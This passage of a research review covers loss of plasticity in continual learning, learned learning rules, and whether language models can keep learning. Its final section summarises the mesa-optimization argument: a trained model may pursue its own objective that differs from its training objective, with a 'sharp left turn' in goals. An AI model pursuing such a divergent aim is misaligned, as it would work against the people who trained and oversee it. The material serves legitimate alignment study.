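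These signs often accompany loss of plasticity, but they do not reliably predict it. For example, some researchers count how many independent patterns a network's hidden units produce, assuming that more patterns give it more to build on. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves that this count can be close to its maximum in a network that cannot learn the next task. The network constructed for the proof has 98 of a possible 100 patterns for 100 inputs, but the new task depends entirely on a missing one. The gradient is exactly zero, so no step size helps, whereas a sufficiently wide random network can learn almost the whole task in one step.

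One proposed measure of a network's ability to learn a new task combines the strength of the gradient on that task with its consistency across batches of data. On two standard tests, it ranked networks more reliably than earlier measures did. But it requires examples of the new task, so a designer cannot use it to predict how a network will cope with tasks that nobody has seen yet.

### Replacing little-used units

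Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to gradient descent. It keeps a running estimate u of how much each hidden unit contributes to the next layer:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|,$$

where h is the unit's output and the w's are its outgoing weights. Every so often, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest u, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit therefore doesn't disturb what the network already computes. It also starts with u = 0, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a while. In the test with 100 classes, the last layer had 512 units and lost about one of them every 200 updates.

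Continual backpropagation did best on the ImageNet tasks and eliminated the loss of plasticity in the test where the number of classes grew. Combined with a small penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation), it also kept the ant improving throughout 50 million steps of constant friction.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning needs a random component that gradient descent lacks. That seems too strong for the image tasks, where L2 regularisation alone, which adds no randomness, let the network keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks. L2 regularisation worked less well for the ant with constant friction, where it kept the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour.

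Other hand-designed remedies address other suspected causes. Lyle and colleagues rescale the weights to their original size and raise the step size when the network needs to replace old features, but only temporarily, because large steps prevent fine adjustments. Dohare and colleagues found that the Adam optimizer made loss of plasticity worse. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that well-chosen activation functions, which determine how a unit responds to its input, can sustain plasticity even with Adam.

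For each of these remedies, Dohare and colleagues tried a grid of settings on the ImageNet tasks and chose the one with the highest average accuracy over 5,000 tasks. A system in use has only one lifetime, so it can't be tuned this way. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) therefore tuned agents on only a small percentage of their lifetime's data. The agents generally performed poorly, much like the earlier step sizes chosen on short runs, but several methods designed to preserve plasticity did surprisingly well.

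### Larger models lose it later

In Dohare and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, larger networks lost less plasticity, so modern language models might be large enough to avoid the problem. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested this in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* with models of 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the tables that turn pieces of text into vectors.

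Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. To measure plasticity, the researchers trained a copy of the model after every cycle on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle. They recorded how quickly the copy's loss fell, then discarded it. They used the same language each time because some languages are harder than others, which would distort a comparison between different languages.

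For most models, training on the other languages made Vietnamese easier to learn at first and harder later. The two smallest got worse right after the first cycle, while the model with 83 million parameters did so only after the seventh. The largest improved by more than 1.5% before the trend reversed. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted the turning point with

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.83},$$

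where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token training blocks. A model ten times larger therefore lasts only about 6.7 times longer. The formula puts the turning point at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

These predictions are uncertain because a 7-billion-parameter model is more than 20 times larger than the largest one tested, and the curve fits two of the eight models poorly. The turning point also marks only where further training stops helping with Vietnamese. The comparison is with the same model after its first cycle, not with a fresh network, so a model past its turning point may still learn Vietnamese faster than an untrained one would. The study gives good evidence that size delays the decline without preventing it, but it doesn't show how much a large model would eventually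 lose.

It also weakens the simple explanations for the loss of plasticity. The 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, although its share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle. In the 106-million-parameter model, the weights shrank for about twelve cycles after learning had begun to decline. Leftover optimizer averages cannot explain the loss either, because the researchers reset the optimizer for every language.

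### Abrupt and gradual change

Most tests of plasticity switch tasks instantly, often by giving every image a new random label. Liu and Mou point out that the world rarely changes this abruptly. The word "sick", for instance, acquired its positive sense while people were still using the negative one. Liu and Mou tested whether the abruptness itself causes the loss of plasticity.

With random labels on handwritten digits, they gradually moved the training targets from the old label toward equal probabilities for all labels, and then toward the new label. When the old and new tasks had no matching examples, they trained on a mixture of old and new data and increased the share of new data step by step.

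With abrupt switches, a small network's training accuracy on the digits fell from 100% to random guessing within 50 tasks. Splitting each switch into two stages helped only partly. With changes of 2% at a time, accuracy stayed nearly perfect for most of the experiment, but fell slightly after about 35 tasks. Finer steps also preserved more plasticity in a small language model learning a series of ciphers.

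Liu and Mou also prove that gradient descent can follow a good solution through any total amount of change if each step is small enough. But the proof assumes that each new loss is a slightly stretched or rotated version of the old one, which guarantees that an equally good solution always lies nearby. This assumes much of what the proof should show. The experiments are therefore better evidence, though they used small networks and mostly artificial tasks. The route through equal probabilities may also help because it trains the network to give up its confident answers before it learns new ones.

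Their results suggest that the standard tests exaggerate how quickly networks lose plasticity under realistic conditions. But abrupt changes cannot be the whole cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these models also eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting performance after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. So abrupt changes may speed up a decline that long training causes anyway.

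Still, the switch to Vietnamese was abrupt, even for the models trained on the constant mixture. The experiment shows that long training makes such a switch harder, but not whether the same models would have had difficulty if Vietnamese had entered their training data gradually. Liu and Mou's results suggest that a gradual change might be easier.

A designer who controls the data can use gradual mixing as a remedy, provided they keep examples of the old task and have enough examples of the new one before the learner needs to perform it. A robot that suddenly finds itself on ice cannot use this remedy, because it must adapt immediately and does not control the data it receives.

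### Training a rule for changing connections

All these remedies are designed by hand. An outer loop could instead train the rule that changes a network's connections. Neuroscientists call such changes "synaptic plasticity", so researchers call these rules "plasticity rules" even when nobody has tested whether the rules preserve the ability to learn over a long life.

Chaudhary (2025), in *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, adds fast weights to some layers of a small transformer. The layer's trained weights stay fixed during a sequence, while the fast weights change at every step. One version follows Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together:

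$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t)\,w_t + \eta_t\,\alpha \odot (p_t\, q_t^{\top}).$$

Here p is the activity entering the layer, q is the activity leaving it, and α holds a separate learning rate for each connection. The network produces η, which controls how much the connections change at each step. The other version replaces the product of activities with the gradient of a loss that the network computes from its outputs.

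The outer loop runs the network through a whole sequence, adds up its errors on the task, and uses gradient descent to adjust the trained weights and the learning rates. The fast weights return to zero before the next sequence. Like Irie and colleagues' changing matrix, they store what the network learns within a sequence.

The results were mixed over three runs of each version. When the network had to tell five kinds of photographs apart after one example of each, the Hebbian version reached 31.9%, the gradient version 27.4% and an ordinary transformer 28.9%, compared with 20% for guessing. Both rules reduced errors in a regression task, but the ordinary transformer did best at remembering simple pairs. The outer loop used only a few hundred episodes per task, so these figures are probably weak evidence of what longer training could achieve. The gradient version became unstable with eight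 layers instead of the usual two.

The sequences lasted between about 10 and 80 steps. Each update in the equation also keeps only a fraction 1 − η of the fast weights, so old changes fade. In a task that required copying five symbols after a 20-step delay, η averaged 0.00043 for the Hebbian version. If η stayed at that value, a stored change would keep 99% of its strength over the delay but only about 1% over 10,000 steps. The outer loop did not penalize this fading because no sequence lasted long enough for it to matter.

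*Oja's plasticity rule overcomes several challenges of training neural networks* (2024) describes an outer loop that learns how to combine several candidate rules. Its network also gets new random weights at the start of every episode, and each episode is a single task.

### The closest case

Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, came closer to training for lasting plasticity. For each weight, their learned optimizer, OPEN, receives the usual gradient information, the dormancy of the unit the weight feeds into, and how much of training has passed. It can also add random noise to some of the agent's weights, which may revive dormant units. The outer loop scores only the agent's reward at the end of training, so an optimizer gets no credit for learning quickly if it then stalls.

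In tests on four small arcade games together, OPEN was the only optimizer with a higher overall score than Adam. When Goldie and colleagues removed dormancy from its inputs, the agents' final reward fell drastically and many more units became dormant. This suggests the outer loop had learned to use dormancy to keep agents learning, even though the score did not measure dormancy. People still chose the optimizer's inputs, and they based those choices on hand-designed remedies.

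| Method | What people design | What the outer loop trains | One life in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | A penalty on large weights | Nothing | 5,000 image tasks |
| Continual backpropagation | Which units to replace, and how | Nothing | 5,000 image tasks |
| OPEN | The inputs and the form of the update | How the inputs determine the update | Training on one game or maze |
| Hebbian fast weights | The form of the update | Trained weights and learning rates | About 10 to 80 steps |

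An agent's data change as it improves, so OPEN's score rewards some plasticity. But each life is a single training run in one environment, not a long series of different tasks.

### What a longer score would require

No published outer loop appears to have trained a learning rule on how well it learns new tasks after hundreds or thousands of earlier ones. The closest work is by Dohare and colleagues, who tuned two or three settings of a hand-designed method based on average accuracy over 5,000 tasks.

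Compute is an obvious obstacle. One of their ImageNet tasks takes 3,000 updates, already more than the 2,000-step runs commonly used to train learned optimizers. A life of 2,000 tasks takes 6 million updates, so an outer loop that made 1,000 adjustments and ran one life for each would need 6 billion.

Liu and Mou's small network lost its ability to learn within 50 tasks, so an outer loop could probably score its whole decline with a practical amount of compute. But the resulting rule might depend on abrupt task switches, so the designer would have to vary how quickly the tasks change. The score would also have to reward retention or reuse, because otherwise the outer loop could produce a trivial learner that resets its weights before every task.

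Even then, a rule that prevents a fast decline in a small network might not prevent a slow one in a large network. If Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' formula holds, an outer loop would have to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 9 trillion tokens before the decline could affect its score even once.

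## Whether language models can be trained to keep learning

A large language model can learn from examples in its prompt, so it may be a natural starting point for a system that adapts for life. But developers usually keep its weights fixed after release, so it can't carry what it learns from one conversation to the next unless it saves notes. Researchers disagree about whether training could make learning from the prompt last, or whether a model has to keep changing its weights to keep learning.

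### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that a model with fixed weights cannot become a long-term learner by imitating one. His example is the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games by trial and error:

1. The Q-network starts with random weights and improves because a learning rule changes them over millions of steps. Each change can build on earlier ones.
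2. Suppose someone records a million steps of this process, trains a transformer to predict the Q-network's next move, and then freezes the transformer's weights.
3. To keep improving for another ten million moves, the transformer would have to achieve with its activations what the Q-network achieves by changing its weights.
4. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would discover the Q-network's learning rule and run it. But training a transformer only finds the best imitation that a transformer can compute, and Byrnes thinks no practical transformer could run a different large learning algorithm internally for millions of steps.
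5. In practice, the only way to get the result of those steps is to carry them out with real weight changes. A system that does this is running the learning algorithm itself, not imitating it.

Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean acquiring new concepts and building on them, as a person does over twenty years in a profession, not just keeping track of more facts. He accepts that a fixed-weight transformer can imitate a few steps of weight change, as von Oswald and colleagues' networks did. He also thinks a language model can imitate someone who has just spent a month studying mathematics. But he doubts that it can imitate the studying itself in a way that would extend to years of work in an unknown field.

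The argument doesn't imply that language models are unintelligent or can never lead to superintelligence, and it doesn't cover systems that keep training their weights. But in the discussion that followed, Byrnes made the broader claim that meta-learning cannot produce a continual learner, even with reinforcement learning in the outer loop.

### Notes as a substitute for weight changes

The main reply is that a language model can write notes and read them later. When a transformer computes a single token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence. But once the model has written the token, its first layer can read it. A model with 50 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore run up to 500,000 layer computations in sequence.

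Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context. Most pages make sense only to someone who understands the earlier material. The explanation of an eigenvector, for example, requires understanding matrices. A student's brain changes over weeks of reading, so the later chapters become easier. But the model's weights stay fixed while it reads the books and its own notes, and Byrnes predicts that it would never understand enough to write useful notes.

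One critic replied that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try another when one fails. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it, so this part of the dispute rests on intuition.

Notes can replace weight changes only if they are much shorter than the changes they stand for. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so writing out a network with a million 16-bit weights would take nearly a million tokens, and the model would need a new copy after every update. Shorter notes may be possible when the new knowledge builds on concepts the model already has, and harder to write when the concepts are new.

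Another reply is that the problem lies with standard transformers, since a recurrent network with a very large memory could store another network's weights there and update them at each step. Byrnes agrees that this is possible in principle, but doubts that training would find such a solution or that it would run with a reasonable amount of compute. Irie and colleagues' self-modifying network, a small learner of this type, had trouble with a third task after learning two. This result is consistent with his doubt, although a larger network trained for longer might do better.

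### Imitating a learner's history

Algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, is close to the procedure in Byrnes's example. It trains a transformer on long records of reinforcement learning agents that improve as they practise. The hope is that the transformer can predict such records well only by learning to improve in the same way.

Byrnes objects that the records also contain good strategies, so a student that reaches its teacher's score in fewer attempts may have learned how to play rather than how to learn. He suggests ending the records before the teacher reaches its best performance, then checking whether the student goes on to find strategies that aren't in them.

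A critic answered with a graph from *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which the student appeared to outperform its teacher. But the student had probably trained on a longer record than the graph showed, and the critic withdrew the example. The critic also cited OmniRL, which trains on randomly generated tasks and can adapt to benchmark tasks from elsewhere, although it doesn't outperform good specialised agents. OmniRL's adaptation would be real but modest learning, like the general learning Kirsch and colleagues found with scrambled digits.

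Someone else in the discussion trained an LSTM to imitate a standard bandit algorithm for 50 steps and reported that the LSTM still worked up to step 100. That algorithm only needs to store each arm's pull count and average reward, which fit easily in an LSTM's memory. How well a network with fixed weights can imitate a learner may therefore depend more on how much the learner has to store than on how long it runs.

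### How much of the argument survives

Step 3 requires more than a learner needs to be useful. A transformer can improve at a game without learning in the same way as the Q-network. A learned method may also need far less data than the one it replaces, as Rabinowitz's learned learners did in linear regression.

Step 4 is a judgement about what is practical, not a proof. It seems reasonable for learning that produces a large body of new knowledge, because the activations have limited room to store it. It is weaker for tasks that mostly recombine what the model already knows. Critics point out that such tasks may include a lot of valuable work, because pretraining has already taught language models so much.

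The broader claim about meta-learning is too broad unless it is limited to models with fixed weights. DiscoRL's outer loop trained a rule that changes an agent's weights over millions of steps, so meta-learning can involve real weight changes. Byrnes also argues that even ambitious searches over learning algorithms explore only about 100 bits of possibilities. The learned optimizers described earlier have about 2,400 trained weights, which allow many more possibilities than that. But none of these systems has been shown to keep learning through a long series of different tasks.

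### Training across several attempts

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for improving without giving it a teacher to imitate. Lin, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), using a method called ORBIT. A language model plays the same instance of a game three times, with the record of earlier attempts in its context. Its reward is the number of successful attempts.

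For each game, the model produces four complete runs of three attempts. Training compares each run's total reward R with the average of the group:

$$\hat{A}^{(k)} = R^{(k)} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} R^{(j)}.$$

If the runs have 0, 1, 1 and 2 successes, the average is 1, so training makes the actions in the last run more likely and those in the first run less likely. Suppose the last run failed its first attempt because the model was exploring, then succeeded twice using what it had found. Training makes that exploration more likely too, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts would have counted the first attempt as a failure. As with Lange and Sprekeler's bandits, exploring becomes worthwhile when the score covers enough time to use the information.

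Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, for 100 updates on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They then fixed its weights and tested it on 256 instances each of two games outside the training set. In one, the model had to find its way through a maze while seeing only the squares around it. In the other, Mastermind, it had to deduce a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. They trained the baseline on the same games but based its reward on single attempts.

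| Model | Maze success, third attempt | Mastermind success, third attempt | New states explored in attempt 2 after failing attempt 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 22% | 27% | 1.64 |
| Single-attempt training | 45% | 21% | 4.11 |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% | 4.69 |

Mastermind gives clearer evidence than the maze. Single-attempt training made the model slightly worse on the third attempt, while ORBIT more than doubled its success rate. In the maze, single-attempt training produced most of the improvement and most of the extra exploration.

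Larger models gained more in later attempts than in the first. A version with 14 billion parameters matched GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, on average over the two games. When comparing model sizes, Lin and colleagues reported the saved version of each model that did best on the third attempt at the test games, so these scores are probably somewhat too high.

Neither test game appeared in training, but Mastermind resembles Wordle in that both require deducing a hidden sequence from feedback. The model had also probably read about mazes and Mastermind during pretraining, so the test didn't require new concepts of the kind Byrnes has in mind. The lifetime was very short, with at most 27 moves in the maze and nine guesses in Mastermind. Lin and colleagues limited the lifetime to three attempts because the model's context holds only about 32,000 tokens.

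Still, this is good evidence that an outer loop can teach a language model to make better use of its failures without changing its weights during the test. It does not show what happens after hundreds of attempts, or when the task changes partway through.

### Changing the prompt or changing the weights

Another reply to Byrnes is that a model could learn something in context and then train the result into its weights. He agrees that this would be real continual learning, so his argument doesn't cover it, but he separately doubts that language models could use it to invent new concepts without outside help. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA (2026) gets new information into the weights faster, using a trained network that turns the information directly into a small set of extra weights. Byrnes doesn't think this counts as continual learning in his sense.

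*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B as its tasks or the facts change. Two leave the weights unchanged, and the others train weights or a compressed form of the context.

| Type of update | Methods | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | GEPA, ACE | Rewrite the instructions or edit a collection of notes |
| Weights, from given answers | SFT, SDFT | Fine-tune on the answers; SDFT also pulls the model toward its previous version |
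| Weights, from the model's own attempts | GRPO, SDPO | Make better attempts more likely |
| Compressed context or temporary weights | Cartridges, In-place TTT | Compress material into a trainable prefix, or adjust some weights while reading |

In the first experiment, the model trained on using software tools, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above where they started. Each subject required its own answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore have been loss of the format rather than loss of knowledge.

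The second experiment tested whether a model can replace outdated facts without damaging others. The researchers used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and facts that did not. GEPA learned more of the changed facts than any other method, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

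That drop was probably an artefact. Many of the Wikipedia edits only reformatted an answer, so the researchers built a cleaner set of real changes and gave partial credit. On this set, SDFT's score on unchanged facts stayed level, though it still failed to learn the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO both scored about 0.22 on the last group of changes, up from 0.17 before training. The gain is small and comes from a single run with only 50 test facts in each group, but it makes rewards look more promising than self-distillation for correcting particular facts.

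The ranking was different when the training signal was noisy. The model trained on one year of company annual reports at a time, from 2015 to 2020, to predict whether each company's share price would rise over the next 30 days. GRPO got worse on both past and future years, probably because random price movements often rewarded the wrong reasoning. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but that figure seems to come from the one remaining future year, which had 50 test reports. The accuracy of random guessing on 50 reports typically varies by about seven percentage points either way.

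The last experiment used chains of actions in an email application, where each step depended on what the agent had already done. With notes from earlier attempts, a 32-billion-parameter model completed 46.5% of three-step chains, compared with 32.4% without them. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 0% to 40% after fine-tuning on successful examples from a stronger agent, but it completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains. Learning from a stronger agent's successes is easier than learning from one's own mistakes, so the smaller model's gain is weak evidence that it could have improved by itself.

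The researchers conclude that different kinds of change call for different updates. The evidence supports this conclusion better than any ranking of the methods, because they used one base model for most of the tests, turned off its reasoning mode, and gave the weight-training methods only about 16 updates per stage. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) also describes limits of self-distillation when a model trains on several subjects in turn.

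### Architectures that keep updating

Designers can build a model whose weights change as it runs, instead of choosing when to retrain it. The 2026 essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two such designs, both from the same group at Google.

Titans adds a small neural network that serves as a memory. For each piece of text, the model computes a key k and a value v, and the memory learns to return v when it receives k. In simplified notation, its weights W change by

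$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \lambda_t \nabla_W \big\lVert M(k_t; W_{t-1}) - v_t \big\rVert^2, \qquad W_t = (1-\delta_t)\,W_{t-1} + S_t.$$

M is the memory's output and λ (lambda) is the step size. The gradient, and so the change to the memory, is small when the memory already returns nearly the right value and larger when the text is surprising. S carries part of each change forward to the next step, η (eta) sets how much is carried, and δ (delta) controls how quickly old information fades. The outer loop trains the model to produce keys, values and rates that make the memory useful. After training, the memory's weights keep changing as the model reads.

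This resembles Irie and colleagues' design but uses a deeper network in place of a single changing matrix. By Byrnes's distinction, the model runs a real weight-changing algorithm and doesn't have to imitate one with fixed weights.

Nested Learning, which Behrouz and colleagues proposed in 2025, extends the idea to most of the model. They describe a standard transformer as having two extremes. Attention adapts to every token but keeps nothing once the context is gone, while the other layers don't change after training. Their architecture, Hope, adds layers that change at intermediate speeds. Each collects changes over a stretch of text and applies them at the end. Over a million tokens, for example, a layer that updates every 1,000 tokens would change 1,000 times, and one that updates every 100,000 tokens would change 10 times. The fast layers can then absorb new material while the slow ones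 preserve older knowledge.

According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Titans answered more than 90% of questions correctly on a test that scatters facts through a million tokens of text, and Hope did the same with ten million. Both models had extra training for the test. These are impressive memory results, but finding facts in a long text is easier than learning a series of new skills.

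A translation experiment comes closer to lifelong adaptation. Behrouz and colleagues replaced the fixed layers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ones that update at different speeds, then trained it on another 15 billion tokens. The model then learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model using ordinary in-context learning forgot most of the first language when it learned the second. With three update speeds, the model did nearly as well as when it learned only one language.

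Two languages make a very short sequence, and a problem like the one Irie and colleagues' learner had might appear only when a third is added. The designs are also largely untested at scale. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, and the largest full Hope model had 1.3 billion. Hope still did worse than standard transformers on some tests of short-term recall.

Test-time training is a broader term for methods that adjust a model's weights while it processes an input. In-place TTT adjusts the weights in selected layers, then resets them before the next input. In the eight-method comparison, it stayed close to the original model on the changed facts and averaged 46.9% on the share-price task, slightly below guessing. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* treats this as a limit of temporary updates. A method that discards its changes cannot build on them, so the result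 doesn't show how an architecture that keeps them would perform.

### Better data or better architecture

An architecture that can keep changing may still fail to learn anything useful. In the discussion below *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, one commenter argues that the main obstacle is data. Long training texts are mostly books, PDFs and short documents that developers have joined. They rarely show someone trying something, failing, getting feedback and improving. The commenter suggests that Titans might already be able to learn this way, but nobody would know because nobody has trained it on suitable examples.

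The same commenter sees architecture as the alternative if such data are too expensive. At the extreme, a model could fine-tune itself on everything it reads, so it would learn continually even without examples of continual learning. Reinforcement learning might produce the same ability, but it is inefficient and needs open-ended environments whose rewards a model cannot exploit.

Another commenter objected that the data for continual learning should come from using the model, and that people have built-in signals for what is surprising or important. The two commenters were partly talking about different kinds of data. A deployed model gets plenty of material to learn from, but the outer loop also needs examples that teach the model how to learn from it. The objection does support building in some of the learning mechanism, since evolution seems to have done this for people.

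Andrew Lampinen's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) is more optimistic about ordinary networks. He points out that developers train language models in several stages with very different data, which would not work if each stage destroyed most of what came before. Larger networks forget less, partly because the weight changes for different tasks interfere less, and pretraining also reduces forgetting. This argument is convincing for a few carefully planned stages. It is weaker evidence that networks can keep learning over a long period, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that size delays the loss of plasticity without preventing it.

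Lampinen thinks the larger weakness is transfer. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts usually learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of earlier ones. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, yet they often learn a new field less efficiently than you would expect from that experience. Improvements may come from combining existing tools, with a model writing notes, retrieving them and later training on them. Or researchers may need to remove the sharp boundary between in-context and in-weights learning, as Nested Learning tries to do.

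The earlier experiments by Kirsch and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues suggest that training and built-in structure can partly replace each other, but lifelong adaptation probably requires both. A model can learn from data what is worth remembering, but it also needs somewhere to store what it has learned once its context is full.

Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model like Titans on equal amounts of text, one on ordinary documents and the other on records of people or agents improving through feedback. They could then compare how well each copy learns a long series of unfamiliar tasks. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

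### Learning in deployed systems

According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, no frontier model in early 2026 could learn by changing its weights during use. Commercial systems instead saved summaries of conversations, searched documents and loaded instruction files at the start of each session. The essay notes that Jeff Dean of Google has said the company could include Titans in future Gemini models, but this is not evidence that it has done so. No laboratory is publicly known to have since released a general-purpose language model that keeps changing its weights as each person uses it.

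Cost is one reason for this. A provider can normally process many users' requests together because the requests all use the same weights. If each user's model is updated separately, the provider has to store and run a version for each user. The first uses may therefore be in companies, where many employees could share a model regularly trained on the firm's code and documents. Lampinen also thinks that practical difficulties like these, more than the methods themselves, often prevent developers from combining notes with frequent weight updates.

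Developers can still improve a commercial product by training each new version on the failures of the previous one. One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's argument suggested counting this as continual learning by the whole series of models. That is a reasonable description of the product, but people choose most of what each new version learns and when.

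## Whether shaping how a system learns also shapes what it aims at

A system could learn as well as its designers hoped and still use what it learns for something they did not want. High training scores do not rule this out, because different aims can lead to the same behaviour on every training task. Experiments with language models suggest that designers can influence what a model learns from ambiguous data, but it is much less clear whether that influence would last in a model that never stops learning.

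### How a trained model could get its own aim

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out the standard version of this concern. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well by an objective the system itself represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did all the searching. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that does such a search. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) Training has a base objective, such as the reward, and the mesa-optimizer has a mesa-objective, which nobody wrote. If the model always acts as well as it can by its own objective, training looks for

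$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})\big], \qquad \text{where } \pi_{\theta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

Here π is the policy, the rule by which the model acts, and the two O's are the objectives. Training compares settings of θ only by how well their policies score, so it cannot distinguish between two mesa-objectives that lead to the same actions.

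Suppose an agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. Aiming for the door and aiming for something red earn the same reward in all of these mazes, so the rewards don't distinguish between the two aims, just as the labels didn't distinguish between the oatmeal rules. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, an agent with the second aim would still navigate well, but it would go to the chair.

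Training may not select between two aims even when the data could distinguish them. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent earns reward when the lamp lights. The delay makes it possible to tell that the reward depends on the lamp rather than the button press. But an agent that aims only to press the button behaves the same way, so training doesn't push it to change.

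Outer alignment, the more familiar problem, is writing a reward that captures what people want. Inner alignment is getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective, and it can fail even when the reward is exactly right.

A learned learner need not be a mesa-optimizer. For example, a network that predicts coin flips by counting heads adapts without searching for anything. The mesa-optimizers that von Oswald and colleagues described had much the same objective as the outer loop that trained them. The concern is about models whose objective differs from the outer loop's.

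### Where inductive bias comes in

For the argument to apply, training has to find a mesa-optimizer, and its objective has to be wrong. Both depend on inductive bias.

Variety in the training tasks favours search, because training cannot prepare a separate answer for every situation. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. Training has P bits of "optimization power", where one bit is enough to halve the set of options. It can use them to tune the model for each of N kinds of situation, or to build a search procedure that contributes x bits in whichever situation arises. Building the procedure costs f(x) bits, so the best amount of search is

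$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\ \Big[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\Big].$$

For illustration, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x².

| Kinds of situation | Bits from the model's own search | Bits of tuning for each situation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 |

The model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, which is rarely true. Still, Kirsch and colleagues found that their transformers similarly switched from memorising to general learning as the number of tasks grew. The variety that makes a learner adaptable may therefore also make it more likely to search.

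A bias toward simplicity favours search, because a general method for solving mazes is shorter to describe than a list of every turn through one long maze. It may also favour the wrong aim, because many objectives fit the training data and some are probably simpler than the one the designers meant. A bias toward fast computation would discourage search, but where search arises anyway, the bias would favour an aim that is quick to compute over the right one.

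Gradient descent improves a model in small steps, so a search procedure that helps only when complete may never develop. Similarly, some of Lange and Sprekeler's networks never learned to explore, although exploring would have earned more reward. Wrong aims may also be easier for training to reach. An agent that pursues a convenient substitute for the real objective only has to learn how its actions affect the substitute. To pursue the real objective, it also has to learn how the two are related.

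Hubinger and colleagues offer these points as hypotheses and chose not to demonstrate them on the systems of 2019. Their weakest step is to infer that most successful mesa-optimizers will have a wrong aim because most aims that fit are wrong. That inference resembles Wolpert's equal weighting of all labellings. A real training process is far more likely to produce some aims than others, so the number of wrong aims matters less than which aims its biases favour.

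### What human evolution does and does not show

Evolution is the usual example of an outer process that produced learners whose aims differ from what it selects for. It selects for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, including through relatives. People want food, comfort and company, and many decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues explain this partly by how much computation it would take to pursue fitness directly. A child who cared only about fitness would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas pain is an immediate signal. They describe the comparison as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

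*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) recounts a disagreement about what human evolution suggests for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that human abilities extended to rockets and medicine while human goals stopped matching reproductive fitness, and that advanced AI could go the same way. They call this change the sharp left turn. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace reply that humans still have children and have not gone extinct, so evolution has arguably not failed.

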